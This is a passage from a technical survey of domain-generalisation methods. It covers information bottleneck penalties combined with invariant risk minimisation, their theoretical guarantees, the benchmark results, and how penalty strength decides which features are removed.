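$$\Phi_{\text{inv}}\cdot Z_{\text{inv}}+\Phi_{\text{spu}}\cdot Z_{\text{spu}}=(\Phi_{\text{inv}}+\Phi_{\text{spu}}A)\cdot Z_{\text{inv}}+\Phi_{\text{spu}}\cdot W^e.$$

Dropping the last term leaves a classifier that uses only invariant features, and this has two consequences:

1. The training predictions stay the same. The original score had the correct sign for every value of the noise, and the noise averages to zero, so the score also has the correct sign without it.
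2. The entropy falls. For independent variables $U$ and $V$, $H(U+V)-H(U)=I(U+V;V)\ge0$. The difference is strictly positive for bounded variables that are not constant, because the largest possible sum occurs only when $V$ has its largest value, so the sum reveals something about $V$.

The classifier with spurious weights therefore cannot have the least entropy. The solution that does uses only invariant features, and their overlap ensures that it remains correct in new domains.

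For example, let $Z_{\text{inv}}$ be $\pm2$ and $Z_{\text{spu}}=Z_{\text{inv}}+W$, where $W$ is $\pm1$, each with equal probability. The sign of $Z_{\text{spu}}$ alone predicts the label perfectly in training. But $Z_{\text{spu}}$ takes four values and has an entropy of 1.39 nats, compared with 0.69 for $Z_{\text{inv}}$. The penalty removes the spurious feature because it is noisier. Deng and Jia give cases where the invariant feature is noisier and IB-IRM selects the spurious one.

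The second part of Theorem 4 covers linear regression with partially informative invariant features. It assumes that the noise in $Y$ correlates with the spurious features in at least one training domain, and that there are more than $2d$ training domains in linear general position, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Under these assumptions, IRM and IB-IRM succeed, but ERM and IB-ERM fail.

The entropy penalty does not contribute to this part of the result. With that many domains, only two linear predictors satisfy the invariance constraint, the correct one and the one that always predicts zero, and the limit on the loss excludes the second. Without that limit, the penalty would favour the zero predictor, because a constant prediction has the lowest possible entropy. ERM fails because the spurious features help predict the noise. For IB-ERM, the proof covers the case where the limit is so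 low that the method must match ERM's training loss.

Another theorem in the appendix generalises the example with $X_a$ and $X_b$. It applies to binary features whose invariant part has the same distribution in all domains, and to encoders that can only keep or drop each feature. In this setting, two training domains are enough for IB-IRM to succeed, while IRM fails. The table combines these results with earlier ones from Arjovsky and colleagues and from Rosenfeld and colleagues. A tick means the method has a guarantee under the assumptions of the relevant theorem.

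| Task | Invariant features | Overlap, invariant | Overlap, spurious | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Full or partial | No | Any | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Classification | Full | Yes | Yes (jointly) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Classification | Full | Yes | No | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Classification | Partial | Yes | Yes | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Classification | Partial | Yes | No | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
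| Regression | Full | Not needed | Not needed | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Regression | Partial | Not needed | Not needed | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |

ERM succeeds in regression when the invariant features are fully informative, because the true weight on every spurious feature is then zero and least squares recovers the true weights given enough data. IB-IRM succeeds in every setting where any of the compared methods does. Ahuja and colleagues recommend it as the default because one rarely knows whether the invariant features are fully informative.

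Ordinary regularisation, which penalises the size of the weights on the observed inputs, would not give the same guarantee. Because $S$ mixes the features, a classifier that uses few features may still need many inputs.

### Learning speed

For training, Ahuja and colleagues penalise the variance of the output instead of its entropy. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so lowering the variance lowers an upper bound on the entropy. Their method adds $\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)$ to each domain's term in the IRMv1 objective, which also includes an invariance penalty with weight $\lambda$.

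Theorem 5 concerns the speed of learning in the two-feature example with $\lambda=0$. Gradient descent without a penalty does eventually reach the ideal classifier there, but very slowly. Recode the label and the features as $\pm1$, let $p$ be the average share of training examples in which the features agree, and use the exponential loss $e^{-Y\cdot\text{score}}$. Let $a=w_{\text{inv}}+w_{\text{spu}}$ and $b=w_{\text{inv}}-w_{\text{spu}}$, which are the correct-side scores when the features agree and when they disagree. The objective splits into two parts:

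$$p\,(e^{-a}+\gamma a^2)+(1-p)\,(e^{-b}+\gamma b^2).$$

With $\gamma>0$, both brackets have their minimum at the same value, so training ends with $a=b$ and hence $w_{\text{spu}}=0$. With $\gamma=0$, neither bracket has a minimum, and $a$ and $b$ grow without bound. At $p=0.9$, examples in which the features agree are nine times as common as those in which they disagree, so $a$ grows faster at first and then stays ahead of $b$ by about $\ln 9$. The ratio $|w_{\text{spu}}/w_{\text{inv}}|=(a-b)/(a+b)$ then shrinks only because $a+b$ grows, which it does logarithmically with time.

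The theorem gives an upper bound on the time IB-ERM takes to reduce this ratio to a target $\epsilon$, and a lower bound on ERM's ratio by then. For $p=0.9$, $\gamma=0.58$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the ratio is at most 0.001 for IB-ERM and at least 0.09 for ERM. These bounds are loose. Solving the equations shows that IB-ERM takes about 17 units of time, while the bound is about 2,600. ERM's ratio is still about 0.15 at time 2,600, and ERM would take about $10^{477}$ units to reach 0.001.

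This argument for the penalty differs from the one in Theorem 4. Even when the spurious features overlap and all of ERM's optimal solutions are good, a real training run may stop long before it reaches one.

### Results on linear test problems

The main synthetic tests come from *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021). Each test has five invariant inputs, five spurious inputs and 10,000 examples per domain. At test time, the spurious inputs are shuffled across examples, so only a model that ignores them reaches the lowest error. An "oracle" model trained on shuffled data shows what error is achievable.

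- Example 1 is regression from causes and effects of the label, with partially informative causes.
- Example 2 imitates cows and camels. The animal determines the label completely, and the background agrees with it in 95%, 97% and 99% of cases in the first three domains. The animal inputs are 100 times smaller than the background inputs, so a model needs very large weights to use them.
- Example 3 is classification with partially informative invariant features, which separate the classes by a small margin. The spurious features separate them by a larger one, but in a different direction in each domain.

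Ahuja and colleagues trained linear models on these problems. They tried 20 random settings per method, chose among them using held-out data from the training domains, and averaged over 50 repetitions. The table gives the mean squared error for Example 1 and the share of misclassified points for the others.

| Problem | Training domains | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
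| Example 1 | 3 | 13.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| Example 1 | 6 | 33.7 | 32.0 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 22.2 |
| Example 2 | 3 | 42% | 0% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Example 2 | 6 | 37% | 2% | 46% | 43% | 0% |
| Example 3 | 3 | 48% | 49% | 48% | 48% | 1% |
| Example 3 | 6 | 33% | 26% | 14% | 19% | 1% |

The errors in Example 1 rise with six domains because the extra domains have noisier labels. The standard deviations of these six-domain errors are larger than their means, so the differences between methods are less certain than in the row above.

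Example 2 gives the clearest support for the penalty. With three domains, IRM is wrong in 45% of test cases, exactly the error of a rule that uses only the background. IB-ERM almost eliminates the error with either number of domains, and rotating the inputs so that each one mixes animal and background barely changes its results.

However, IB-IRM fails on Example 2 with six domains, at 43%, although the theory favours it wherever IB-ERM works. The theorem assumes exact constraints, while the practical method balances two penalties with weights that the search has to find. The invariance penalty does not help in this problem and may have pulled training towards IRM's solution. When Ahuja and colleagues switched each penalty on and off in a separate comparison with six domains, the information penalty helped most on Example 2, and the invariance penalty alone was best on Example 1.

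Results on Example 3 depend on the number of domains. All four methods perform at chance with three domains, and IRM does best with six. This fits the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues, since IRM needs more domains than spurious dimensions and Example 3 has five spurious dimensions. Aubin and colleagues found the same transition when they varied the number of domains.

### Results on images

In covariate-shift Coloured MNIST, the labels are the ten digits, without noise, and each digit has an assigned colour. All images in one training domain have their digit's assigned colour. In the other, 90% do and the rest have a random colour. All colours are random in the test domain.

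The other two data sets are more realistic. Terra Incognita contains camera-trap photographs from Beery and colleagues, here from four locations, one of which served as the test domain. The COCO data set contains images of objects from ten classes on coloured backgrounds. Each class has one background colour in 80% of its training images, and the test images use colours absent from training. Ahuja and colleagues classify both data sets as fully informative because they assume that the labellers did not rely on the background.

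| Data set | Invariant features | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, covariate shift | Full | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Coloured MNIST, anti-causal | Partial | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita | Full (assumed) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO | Full (assumed) | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

On the covariate-shift version, the penalty adds about 11 percentage points to ERM's accuracy and 10 to IRM's, while the invariance constraint adds almost nothing. The theory predicts this pattern for fully informative features. Both penalised methods still fall far short of an oracle trained on images with uninformative colours, which reached 99.0%.

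Theorem 4 probably doesn't explain this gain, though. Some training images show each digit in the wrong colours, so the test domain contains no new combinations of digit and colour. Under joint overlap, Theorem 3 implies that a linear ERM classifier with enough data and training would succeed. The same is true of Example 2, where every combination of animal and background also occurs in training. Slow learning, as in Theorem 5, is a more plausible reason for ERM's failure in both cases. COCO and Terra Incognita are better tests of Theorem 4, because their test images have backgrounds that are absent from training.

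On the anti-causal version, IB-ERM's 50.2% is well above ERM's score but no better than guessing between two classes. The penalty has probably removed nearly all information about both colour and shape. IRM and IB-IRM come close to the oracle's 70.4%, but Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty weights with labelled data from the test domain, as Arjovsky and colleagues had done. When they tuned with data from only the training domains, all four methods scored between 16% and 19%. Models that use colour score well on a validation set in which colour still predicts the label. On the covariate-shift version, the results hardly depended on which domains the validation data came from.

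The evidence from the realistic images is weaker. IB-ERM beat ERM by 6.6 points on Terra Incognita, but this result comes from one test location and three training runs, and ERM's standard deviation was 4.4 points. IRM also beat ERM there, which the theory does not predict. On COCO, IB-ERM beat ERM by 9.0 points with an untuned penalty weight. IB-IRM gained only 2.4 points, and Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would put more weight on the information penalty. On both data sets, the simpler IB-ERM did better than IB-IRM, the method they recommend as the default.

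*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) reports further experiments that support combining IRM with an information bottleneck, and explains the results using Ahuja and colleagues' theory.

### What the theory leaves open

All the theorems are for linear models. If the input is an invertible non-linear function of the features, one would have to recover the features before applying the linear results. Ahuja and colleagues point out that the known methods for doing this, called non-linear independent component analysis, need strong assumptions about how the features depend on one another. They expect several of their results to extend to piecewise linear functions but do not prove it.

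The experiments also depart from the theorems by minimising a variance instead of the entropy of the output. In both versions of Coloured MNIST, the penalty acts on the 256 values of the last hidden layer, because it worked much better there than on the output. The paper describes tighter approximations of entropy in many dimensions as an open problem. It also acknowledges that IB-IRM inherits the known weaknesses of the IRMv1 penalty, including its failures in non-linear models.

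## How is information penalised in a neural network?

Ahuja and colleagues proved theorems about the entropy of the representation, but penalised its variance in their experiments. Every practical method makes a similar substitution, because in an ordinary network the exact information is either infinite or almost always constant. The substitutes differ in what they bound, and this affects which features they remove.

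### Why the exact quantity cannot serve as a penalty

In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) prove that $I(X;Z)$ is infinite for almost every choice of weights in a network without internal noise, if the input is continuous and the activation function is a common one such as tanh, sigmoid or leaky ReLU.

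To see why, let a feature $x$ be any number between 0 and 1, and let the encoder output $z=0.001x$. Multiplying $z$ by 1,000 recovers $x$ exactly, so $z$ carries infinitely many bits about $x$. Shrinking the weight further doesn't reduce this information unless the weight reaches exactly zero. Narrower layers don't help either, because a network can encode its input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations with essentially no loss, according to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020).

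Real training sets are finite, which avoids this problem but creates another. If $N$ different images all get different codes, then $I(X;Z)=\ln N$ whatever the weights are, or 10.8 nats for 50,000 images. This value changes only when two images start or stop sharing exactly the same code, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot reduce it.

Mutual information also ignores the distance between codes. Suppose two encoders each map four equally large groups of images, two of cows and two of camels, to the codes 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first encoder gives the cows codes 1 and 2, so a single threshold separates the classes. The second gives them codes 1 and 3, so no single threshold does. Both encoders have the same $I(X;Z)$ and the same $I(Z;Y)$, so the information bottleneck doesn't prefer the one whose classes are easier to separate.

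Adding random noise to the representation helps with all three problems. The information becomes finite and varies smoothly with the weights, and codes that lie close together become hard to tell apart. Amjad and Geiger also consider rounding the codes, measuring only the information in the final decision, and replacing mutual information with a better-behaved quantity. They attribute the reported successes of information-bottleneck training to such changes rather than to the principle. Their warning seems fair, since two "information penalties" can behave very differently.

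### The limits of estimating information from samples

With noise, the information is finite but still has to be estimated. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that computes a lower bound on mutual information from $N$ examples and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the data distribution. They prove that for $N\ge50$ its output is at most $2\ln N+5$ in at least 96% of cases. For 50,000 examples this limit is about 27 nats. Certifying 100 nats would take more than $10^{20}$ examples.

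The proof uses the birthday paradox. Suppose someone draws 1,000 cards from a deck, replacing each one, and no card comes up twice. A deck of 50 million different cards would give this result 99% of the time, and an infinite deck would always give it. We can't tell the two decks apart from these draws, so a lower bound on entropy that is valid for both can't exceed the entropy of the smaller one, $\ln(5\times10^7)\approx17.7$ nats.

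The theorem limits only lower bounds. A penalty needs an upper bound, because pushing an upper bound down eventually forces the information down, whereas pushing a lower bound down may only make the bound looser. McAllester and Stratos point out that upper bounds on entropy don't have the same sampling problem. The average cross-entropy of a model $q$ is never below the entropy it approximates, and it can be estimated well from ordinary samples. However, the difference between two such upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information.

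### Four substitutes

In a small example, an encoder's single output is a mean $\mu(x)$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma=0.5$. Half the images come from one camera and get mean 1, and the other half come from a second camera and get mean $-1$. The output then carries 0.63 nats of information about the input, slightly less than $\ln2\approx0.69$, because the noise occasionally makes the camera hard to identify.

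**Variance.** A Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance, so $h(Z)\le\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,\mathrm{Var}(Z))$. Subtracting the entropy of the noise gives

$$I(X;Z)\ \le\ \tfrac12\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu(X))}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

In the example this bound is $\tfrac12\ln5\approx0.80$ nats. Methods usually penalise the variance itself, which lowers the bound. The bound is loose when the codes form tight clusters. With cluster means of $3$ and $-3$, it rises to 1.81 nats, although two clusters can never carry more than 0.69 nats. A variance penalty therefore also discourages a network from moving its classes far apart, even though this separation would do no harm.

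**KL divergence to a fixed prior.** *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) uses an encoder that outputs both a mean and a noise level for every input. The method compares the resulting distribution $p(z\mid x)$ with a fixed distribution $r(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian, and penalises the average divergence:

$$\mathbb E_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\,]=I(X;Z)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\,]\ \ge\ I(X;Z).$$

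The inequality holds because a KL divergence is never negative, which is also the argument in *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023). For one Gaussian output and a standard Gaussian prior, the penalty on a single input is

$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\big).$$

With $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$ this gives $\tfrac12(1+0.25-1+1.386)\approx0.82$ nats. The value is the same for $\mu=-1$, so the average is also 0.82. The penalty is zero only when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ for every input, in which case the output is pure noise. The network can therefore reduce the penalty on an output it doesn't need by making that output mostly noise.

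The network draws $\varepsilon$ from a standard Gaussian and computes $z=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, so that gradients can reach $\mu$ and $\sigma$ despite the randomness. If the noise level is fixed instead of learned, the only part of the penalty that still depends on the weights is $\tfrac12\mathbb E\lVert Z\rVert^2$, as *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) points out. The variational penalty is then nearly a variance penalty, except that it also pulls the average output towards zero.

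**Contrastive upper bound.** The estimator in *CLUB* (2020) compares how well each code fits its own input with how well it fits inputs drawn at random:

$$I_{\mathrm{CLUB}}(X;Z)=\mathbb E_{p(x,z)}[\ln p(z\mid x)]-\mathbb E_{p(x)}\mathbb E_{p(z)}[\ln p(z\mid x)]\ \ge\ I(X;Z).$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. In the example, the mean squared distance from a code to the mean for its own input is 0.25, and to the mean for a random input it is 2.25. Dividing the difference by $2\sigma^2=0.5$ gives 4 nats, more than six times the true value. With fixed Gaussian noise, CLUB always equals $\mathrm{Var}(\mu(X))/\sigma^2$, so it also reduces to a variance penalty.

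CLUB is more useful for limiting the information between $Z$ and something other than the input, such as a second set of latent variables. The true conditional distribution is then unknown, so a second network has to approximate it, and CLUB is no longer automatically an upper bound on the information. For example, if the approximation ignores its input, CLUB is zero however much information the two variables share.

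In domain-adversarial training, the domain head's loss $\mathcal L_d$ gives only a lower bound on the information about the domain, $H(D)-\mathcal L_d\le I(Z;D)$, whereas a penalty needs an upper bound. In the example, where the domain is the camera, an adversary that uses only the sign of $Z$ measures 0.58 of the 0.63 nats. An adversary can also miss all of the information. If two binary outputs differ for one camera and agree for the other, the pair identifies the camera with certainty, but a linear adversary does no better than chance.

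| Substitute | What it bounds | Direction | Value in the example (true value 0.63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian bound from the variance | $I(X;Z)$ | Upper | 0.80 |
| KL divergence to a standard Gaussian | $I(X;Z)$ | Upper | 0.82 |
| CLUB | $I(X;Z)$, or information with another variable | Upper, if $p(z\mid x)$ is known | 4.00 |
| Adversary that uses only the sign | $I(Z;D)$ | Lower | 0.58 |

The limit of $2\ln N+5$ nats hardly matters for the adversary, because information about the domain can't exceed the logarithm of the number of domains, which is about 1.1 nats for three domains.

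### The invariant information bottleneck

Li and colleagues put the variational bottleneck to work in domain generalisation. Their method, the invariant information bottleneck (IIB), asks for a representation that predicts the label, satisfies sufficiency and carries little other information about the input:

$$\max\ I(Z;Y)-\lambda\,I(Y;D\mid Z)-\beta\,I(X;Z).$$

It has an encoder and two predictors, one of which also receives the domain. A training step goes as follows:

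1. The encoder computes a mean and a noise level for each example and draws $Z$.
2. The domain-blind predictor predicts $Y$ from $Z$, with cross-entropy loss $L_i$. This loss estimates $H(Y\mid Z)$.
3. The domain-aware predictor predicts $Y$ from $Z$ and $D$, with loss $L_d$. This loss estimates $H(Y\mid Z,D)$.
4. The KL divergence to the prior gives the compression term $L_z$.
5. The domain-aware predictor adjusts its weights to lower $L_d$.
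6. The encoder and the domain-blind predictor adjust theirs to lower $L_i+\beta L_z+\lambda(L_i-L_d)$.

The difference $L_i-L_d$ estimates $I(Y;D\mid Z)$, which is zero under sufficiency. Unlike the gradient penalty in IRMv1, this term also works with non-linear predictors. However, it is a difference between two upper bounds, and the whole objective is the tractable lower bound that Li and colleagues describe only if the domain-aware predictor is optimal. A weak domain-aware predictor makes the representation look more invariant than it is.

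On Coloured MNIST, leaving compression aside, the objective is lower for shape alone than for shape and colour together only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 24. This is because adding colour reduces the lowest possible label loss from 0.81 bits to 0.51 bits, while also knowing the domain reduces it by only another 0.012 bits. Li and colleagues searched values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 100.

The version published in 2022 reports two experiments with synthetic shortcuts, one on covariate-shift Coloured MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, half the training images in each class carry a pattern of coloured lines assigned to that class, and the test images have no lines.

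| Method | Coloured MNIST, covariate shift | CIFAR-10 with lines |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 11.2% | 65.6% |
| IRM | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| IB-ERM | 58.5% | 69.7% |
| IB-IRM | 71.8% | 65.8% |
| IIB | 74.2% | 71.0% |

IIB comes first in both, but its lead over the best earlier bottleneck method is small. On Coloured MNIST the lead is 2.4 points, and the standard deviation of IIB's score is 4.8. ERM's 11.2% is far below the 60.3% that Ahuja and colleagues measured on a data set of the same name, so the set-ups must have differed and the scores are comparable only within each paper. The experiments that switch off one penalty at a time don't help to explain the gain, because their reported test scores are identical for the two data sets, probably through a copying error.

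On the seven data sets of DomainBed, a standard test suite for domain generalisation, IIB averaged 64.9%. The next best method averaged 64.0%, ERM 63.2% and IRM 62.0%. IIB did best on three of the larger photograph and drawing collections.

The compression weight $\beta$ needed careful tuning. On rotated handwritten digits, with $\lambda=100$ and a non-linear predictor, accuracy fell from 97.3% at $\beta=0.0001$ to 63.2% at $\beta=0.001$.

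### Penalising only the spread within each class

A penalty on $H(Z)$ or $I(X;Z)$ also discourages information about the label, which the network needs. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, penalise the conditional entropy instead:

$$H(Z\mid Y)=H(Z)-I(Z;Y).$$

An encoder that gives each of ten equally common digits its own code has $H(Z)=\ln10\approx2.3$ nats but $H(Z\mid Y)=0$. Penalising $H(Z\mid Y)$ instead of $H(Z)$ penalises variation within a class but not the information that distinguishes classes. This penalty is the entropy version of the information bottleneck, with compression and label information weighted equally.

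In the earlier example with two binary features, the label equals $X_{\text{inv}}$, and $X_{\text{spu}}$ agrees with it in 90% of cases. Conditional entropy distinguishes these features, but entropy alone doesn't.

| Features kept | $H(Z)$ | $H(Z\mid Y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.02 | 0.33 |
| $X_{\text{inv}}$ | 0.69 | 0 |
| $X_{\text{spu}}$ | 0.69 | 0.33 |

A constant representation also has a conditional entropy of zero, so the method still needs a prediction loss.

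Nguyen and colleagues prove a recovery result under three main assumptions:

1. The invariant and spurious features are independent given the label.
2. The invariant feature has the lower conditional entropy, $H(Z_{\text{inv}}\mid Y)<H(Z_{\text{sp}}\mid Y)$.
3. The network learns a mixture $Z=aZ_{\text{inv}}+bZ_{\text{sp}}$, and $Z$ and both features have variance 1 within each class.

The first and third assumptions imply $a^2+b^2=1$. A standard inequality for sums of independent variables then gives

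$$H(Z\mid Y)\ \ge\ a^2H(Z_{\text{inv}}\mid Y)+b^2H(Z_{\text{sp}}\mid Y)\ \ge\ H(Z_{\text{inv}}\mid Y).$$

By the second assumption, the last two quantities are equal only if $b=0$. Setting the limit on conditional entropy to exactly $H(Z_{\text{inv}}\mid Y)$ therefore removes the spurious part. In practice nobody knows this value, so the penalty weight has to be tuned.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which can fail. In the original Coloured MNIST, shape disagrees with the label in 25% of cases and colour in 15% on average. The conditional entropy is 0.56 nats for shape and 0.42 for colour, so the penalty favours colour.

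The results fit this calculation. On the covariate-shift version, where the digit determines the label, the method reached 85.7%, against 71.8% for both IB-ERM and IB-IRM. On the original version it scored 17.5%, no better than the four methods it was compared with. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the success to colour and digit being independent given the label. But this also holds in the original version, so the second assumption explains the difference better. Tuning on data from the training domains probably contributed to the failure too, as it did in the experiments of Ahuja and colleagues.

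The implementation also differs from the proof. Since $H(Z\mid Y)=H(Z)+H(Y\mid Z)-H(Y)$ and $H(Y)$ is fixed, the method minimises the first two terms. For $H(Z)$ it adapts the code of Ahuja and colleagues, which penalises variance. Under the third assumption every mixture has the same variance within each class, so variance doesn't reflect the difference in entropy that the proof relies on. For $H(Y\mid Z)$ the method uses a variational classification loss. The improvement over IB-IRM may therefore come partly from the extra weight this loss puts on accurate classification.

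With six training domains, the method scored 84% on Example 3 of Aubin and colleagues' linear tests, while IRM scored 86%. On a version with scrambled inputs, the method scored 90% and IRM scored 86%. The standard deviations are 17 to 19 points, so neither result shows that one method is better. With three training domains, the method too scored close to chance.

### What happens as the penalty grows stronger?

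In the exact theory, the strength of the penalty hardly matters when the input determines the label. For any $t$ up to $H(Y)$, an encoder can keep $t$ nats that are all about the label, so that $I(X;Z)=I(Z;Y)=t$. The information-bottleneck objective $I(X;Z)-\beta I(Z;Y)$ then equals $(1-\beta)t$. Minimising it means keeping everything about the label ($t=H(Y)$) when $\beta>1$ and nothing ($t=0$) when $\beta<1$. No value of $\beta$ makes an intermediate $t$ the only best choice. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* shows that nearly the same holds when the labels are slightly noisy, and that the entropy version of the objective has the same problem.

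The substitutes behave differently, because they depend on the size of the weights. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse this with Landau theory, which physicists use to describe phase transitions such as a magnet losing its magnetism at a critical temperature. In their simplest model, one feature $x$ passes through an encoder weight $w$ and a predictor weight $\theta$, so the prediction is $w\theta x$. Training minimises

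$$L_0-a\,w\theta+\frac{m}{2}(w\theta)^2+\frac{\mu}{2}(w^2+\theta^2)+\frac{\lambda_2\gamma}{2}w^2+\frac{\lambda_4\gamma}{2}(w\theta)^2.$$

Here $a=\mathbb E[xY]$ measures how well the feature predicts the label, $m=\mathbb E[x^2]$ is the feature's size, and $\mu$ is the weight decay, an ordinary penalty on large weights. The sensitivity $\gamma$ measures how much the feature differs between domains. The last two terms are the penalties under study, one quadratic in the weights with strength $\lambda_2$ and the other quartic with strength $\lambda_4$.

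Write $A=\mu+\lambda_2\gamma$ and $B=m+\lambda_4\gamma$. Setting both derivatives to zero gives $Aw=\theta(a-Bw\theta)$ and $\mu\theta=w(a-Bw\theta)$. Multiplying the two equations and cancelling $w\theta$ leaves $(a-Bw\theta)^2=A\mu$, so the trained weight on the feature is

$$|w\theta|=\frac{\max\big(0,\ |a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{m+\lambda_4\gamma}.$$

The quadratic strength appears in the numerator, so it removes the feature completely at a finite threshold:

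$$\lambda_{2,c}=\frac{a^2/\mu-\mu}{\gamma}.$$

The strength of the quartic penalty appears only in the denominator, so it shrinks the weight but never makes it zero. When the weights are very small, the benefit of using the feature, $a\,w\theta$, is quadratic in the weights, so a quadratic penalty can outweigh it but a quartic penalty becomes negligible.

#### A window for removing the shortcut

Since the threshold differs between features, some strengths may remove a shortcut and keep a stable feature. Wang and colleagues provide the numbers for one case. The label is $1$ or $-1$, the stable feature has $a=0.6$, the shortcut has $a=0.8$ on average, and $\mu=0.2$. The penalty is the squared difference between domain means, the simplest form of MMD. With 256 examples per domain, the measured sensitivity is 5.09 for the shortcut and 0.0286 for the stable feature. Treating each feature separately,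 the thresholds are

$$\frac{0.64/0.2-0.2}{5.09}\approx0.59\ \text{(shortcut)},\qquad \frac{0.36/0.2-0.2}{0.0286}\approx56\ \text{(stable)}.$$

Any penalty strength between 0.59 and 56 removes the shortcut and keeps at least some of the stable feature. The next table uses the formula for $|w\theta|$ to show each weight as a share of its value without the penalty. The quartic columns use the same sensitivities.

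| Strength | Shortcut, quadratic | Stable, quadratic | Shortcut, quartic | Stable, quartic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 35% | 99% | 56% | 99% |
| 1 | 0% | 97% | 28% | 98% |
| 10 | 0% | 72% | 4% | 83% |
| 60 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 44% |

The stable feature has the same distribution in every domain, so its true sensitivity is zero and the measured 0.0286 is sampling error. With 8,192 examples per domain, the measured value falls to about 0.0005 and the window extends from 0.56 to about 3,000. More data per domain therefore makes the strength much easier to choose. The stable feature was also degraded earlier with smaller samples in the paper's training runs.

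#### Which methods belong to which class

Wang and colleagues classify many existing penalties by expanding them for small weights. Matching domain means and Koyama and Yamaguchi's penalty on gradient differences are both quadratic, while Deep CORAL's penalty on covariances is quartic. IRMv1 is quartic at first, but its higher-order terms can make a shortcut shrink unevenly and then drop sharply. A domain adversary adds terms that change during training, which is consistent with its unstable results. Networks with up to three hidden layers showed the same broad patterns, although at different strengths.

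The researchers also tested the methods on MNIST digits with a bright corner marker as the shortcut. In new domains where the marker's meaning was reversed, ERM had an area under the curve of 0.215. This measure is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5.

When every training domain contained the same digit images, matching the means raised the score to 0.734 and cut the response to the marker to 1% of ERM's. V-REx, which puts a quartic penalty on the variance of the loss across domains, scored 0.735. So a quartic penalty can be good enough in practice, even though it never removes the shortcut completely. When the domains contained different digit images, V-REx reached only 0.545 at the reported penalty strength, and the methods generally damaged the digit features more. This matches the formula, because differences between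 the digit images make the stable features look sensitive to the domain.

#### Where a variance penalty belongs

Wang and colleagues don't analyse a variance penalty, but in their model it is quadratic. If the representation is $Z=wx$, then $\mathrm{Var}(Z)=w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$, so the penalty can remove a feature at a finite strength. The same is true of the KL penalty and CLUB when the noise is fixed. If the penalty acts on the final output $w\theta x$ instead, the variance is $w^2\theta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$, which is quartic. This may be one reason Ahuja and colleagues found that their penalty worked much better on the last hidden layer than on the output.

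However, the domain sensitivity $\gamma$ plays no part in a variance penalty. A penalty of $\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)$ replaces $\gamma$ in the threshold with $2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$. In the example above, the variance within a domain is 1.36 for the stable feature and 0.98 on average for the shortcut. The thresholds are then

$$\frac{1.6}{2.72}\approx0.59\ \text{(stable)},\qquad \frac{3.0}{1.96}\approx1.53\ \text{(shortcut)}.$$

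The stable feature now disappears first, so no penalty strength removes only the shortcut. Pooling the domains before measuring the variance lowers the second figure to 0.76 but doesn't change which feature disappears first.

The penalty correctly removes the spurious feature before the invariant one when the spurious feature is a noisier copy of the invariant one. In the earlier illustration of Theorem 4, $Z_{\text{inv}}$ is $\pm2$ and $Z_{\text{spu}}$ adds independent noise of $\pm1$. With $\mu=0.2$, the variance penalty removes the spurious feature at a strength of 1.98 and the invariant one at 2.48, so only a narrow range of strengths removes the spurious feature alone.

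Pseudo-invariant features are a problem for both kinds of penalty. If a feature shows no differences between the training domains, then $\gamma=0$ and a penalty on such differences cannot remove it, however strong the penalty is. A variance penalty acts on the feature, but may remove the cause first. In Li and colleagues' regression example, with $\mu=0.2$ and data from the first training domain, the threshold is 2.4 for the cause $X_1$ and 3.7 for the pseudo-invariant combination $X'$.

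## How does a causal graph over time help to find stable features?

Neither kind of penalty in the previous section reliably removes the pseudo-invariant combination $X'$, which consists of effects of the label. Data recorded over time offer extra evidence, because an effect cannot come before its cause. A temporal causal graph represents this constraint by giving each variable a time index and allowing arrows only from earlier to later variables or between variables at the same moment.

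Take the task of recognising an activity from a video with frames $x_1,\dots,x_T$, where the domain $D$ is the place of filming. The graph contains these arrows:

- $z_{t-1}\to z_t$: a person's posture and movement at one moment affect the next. These states are latent, meaning that nobody records them.
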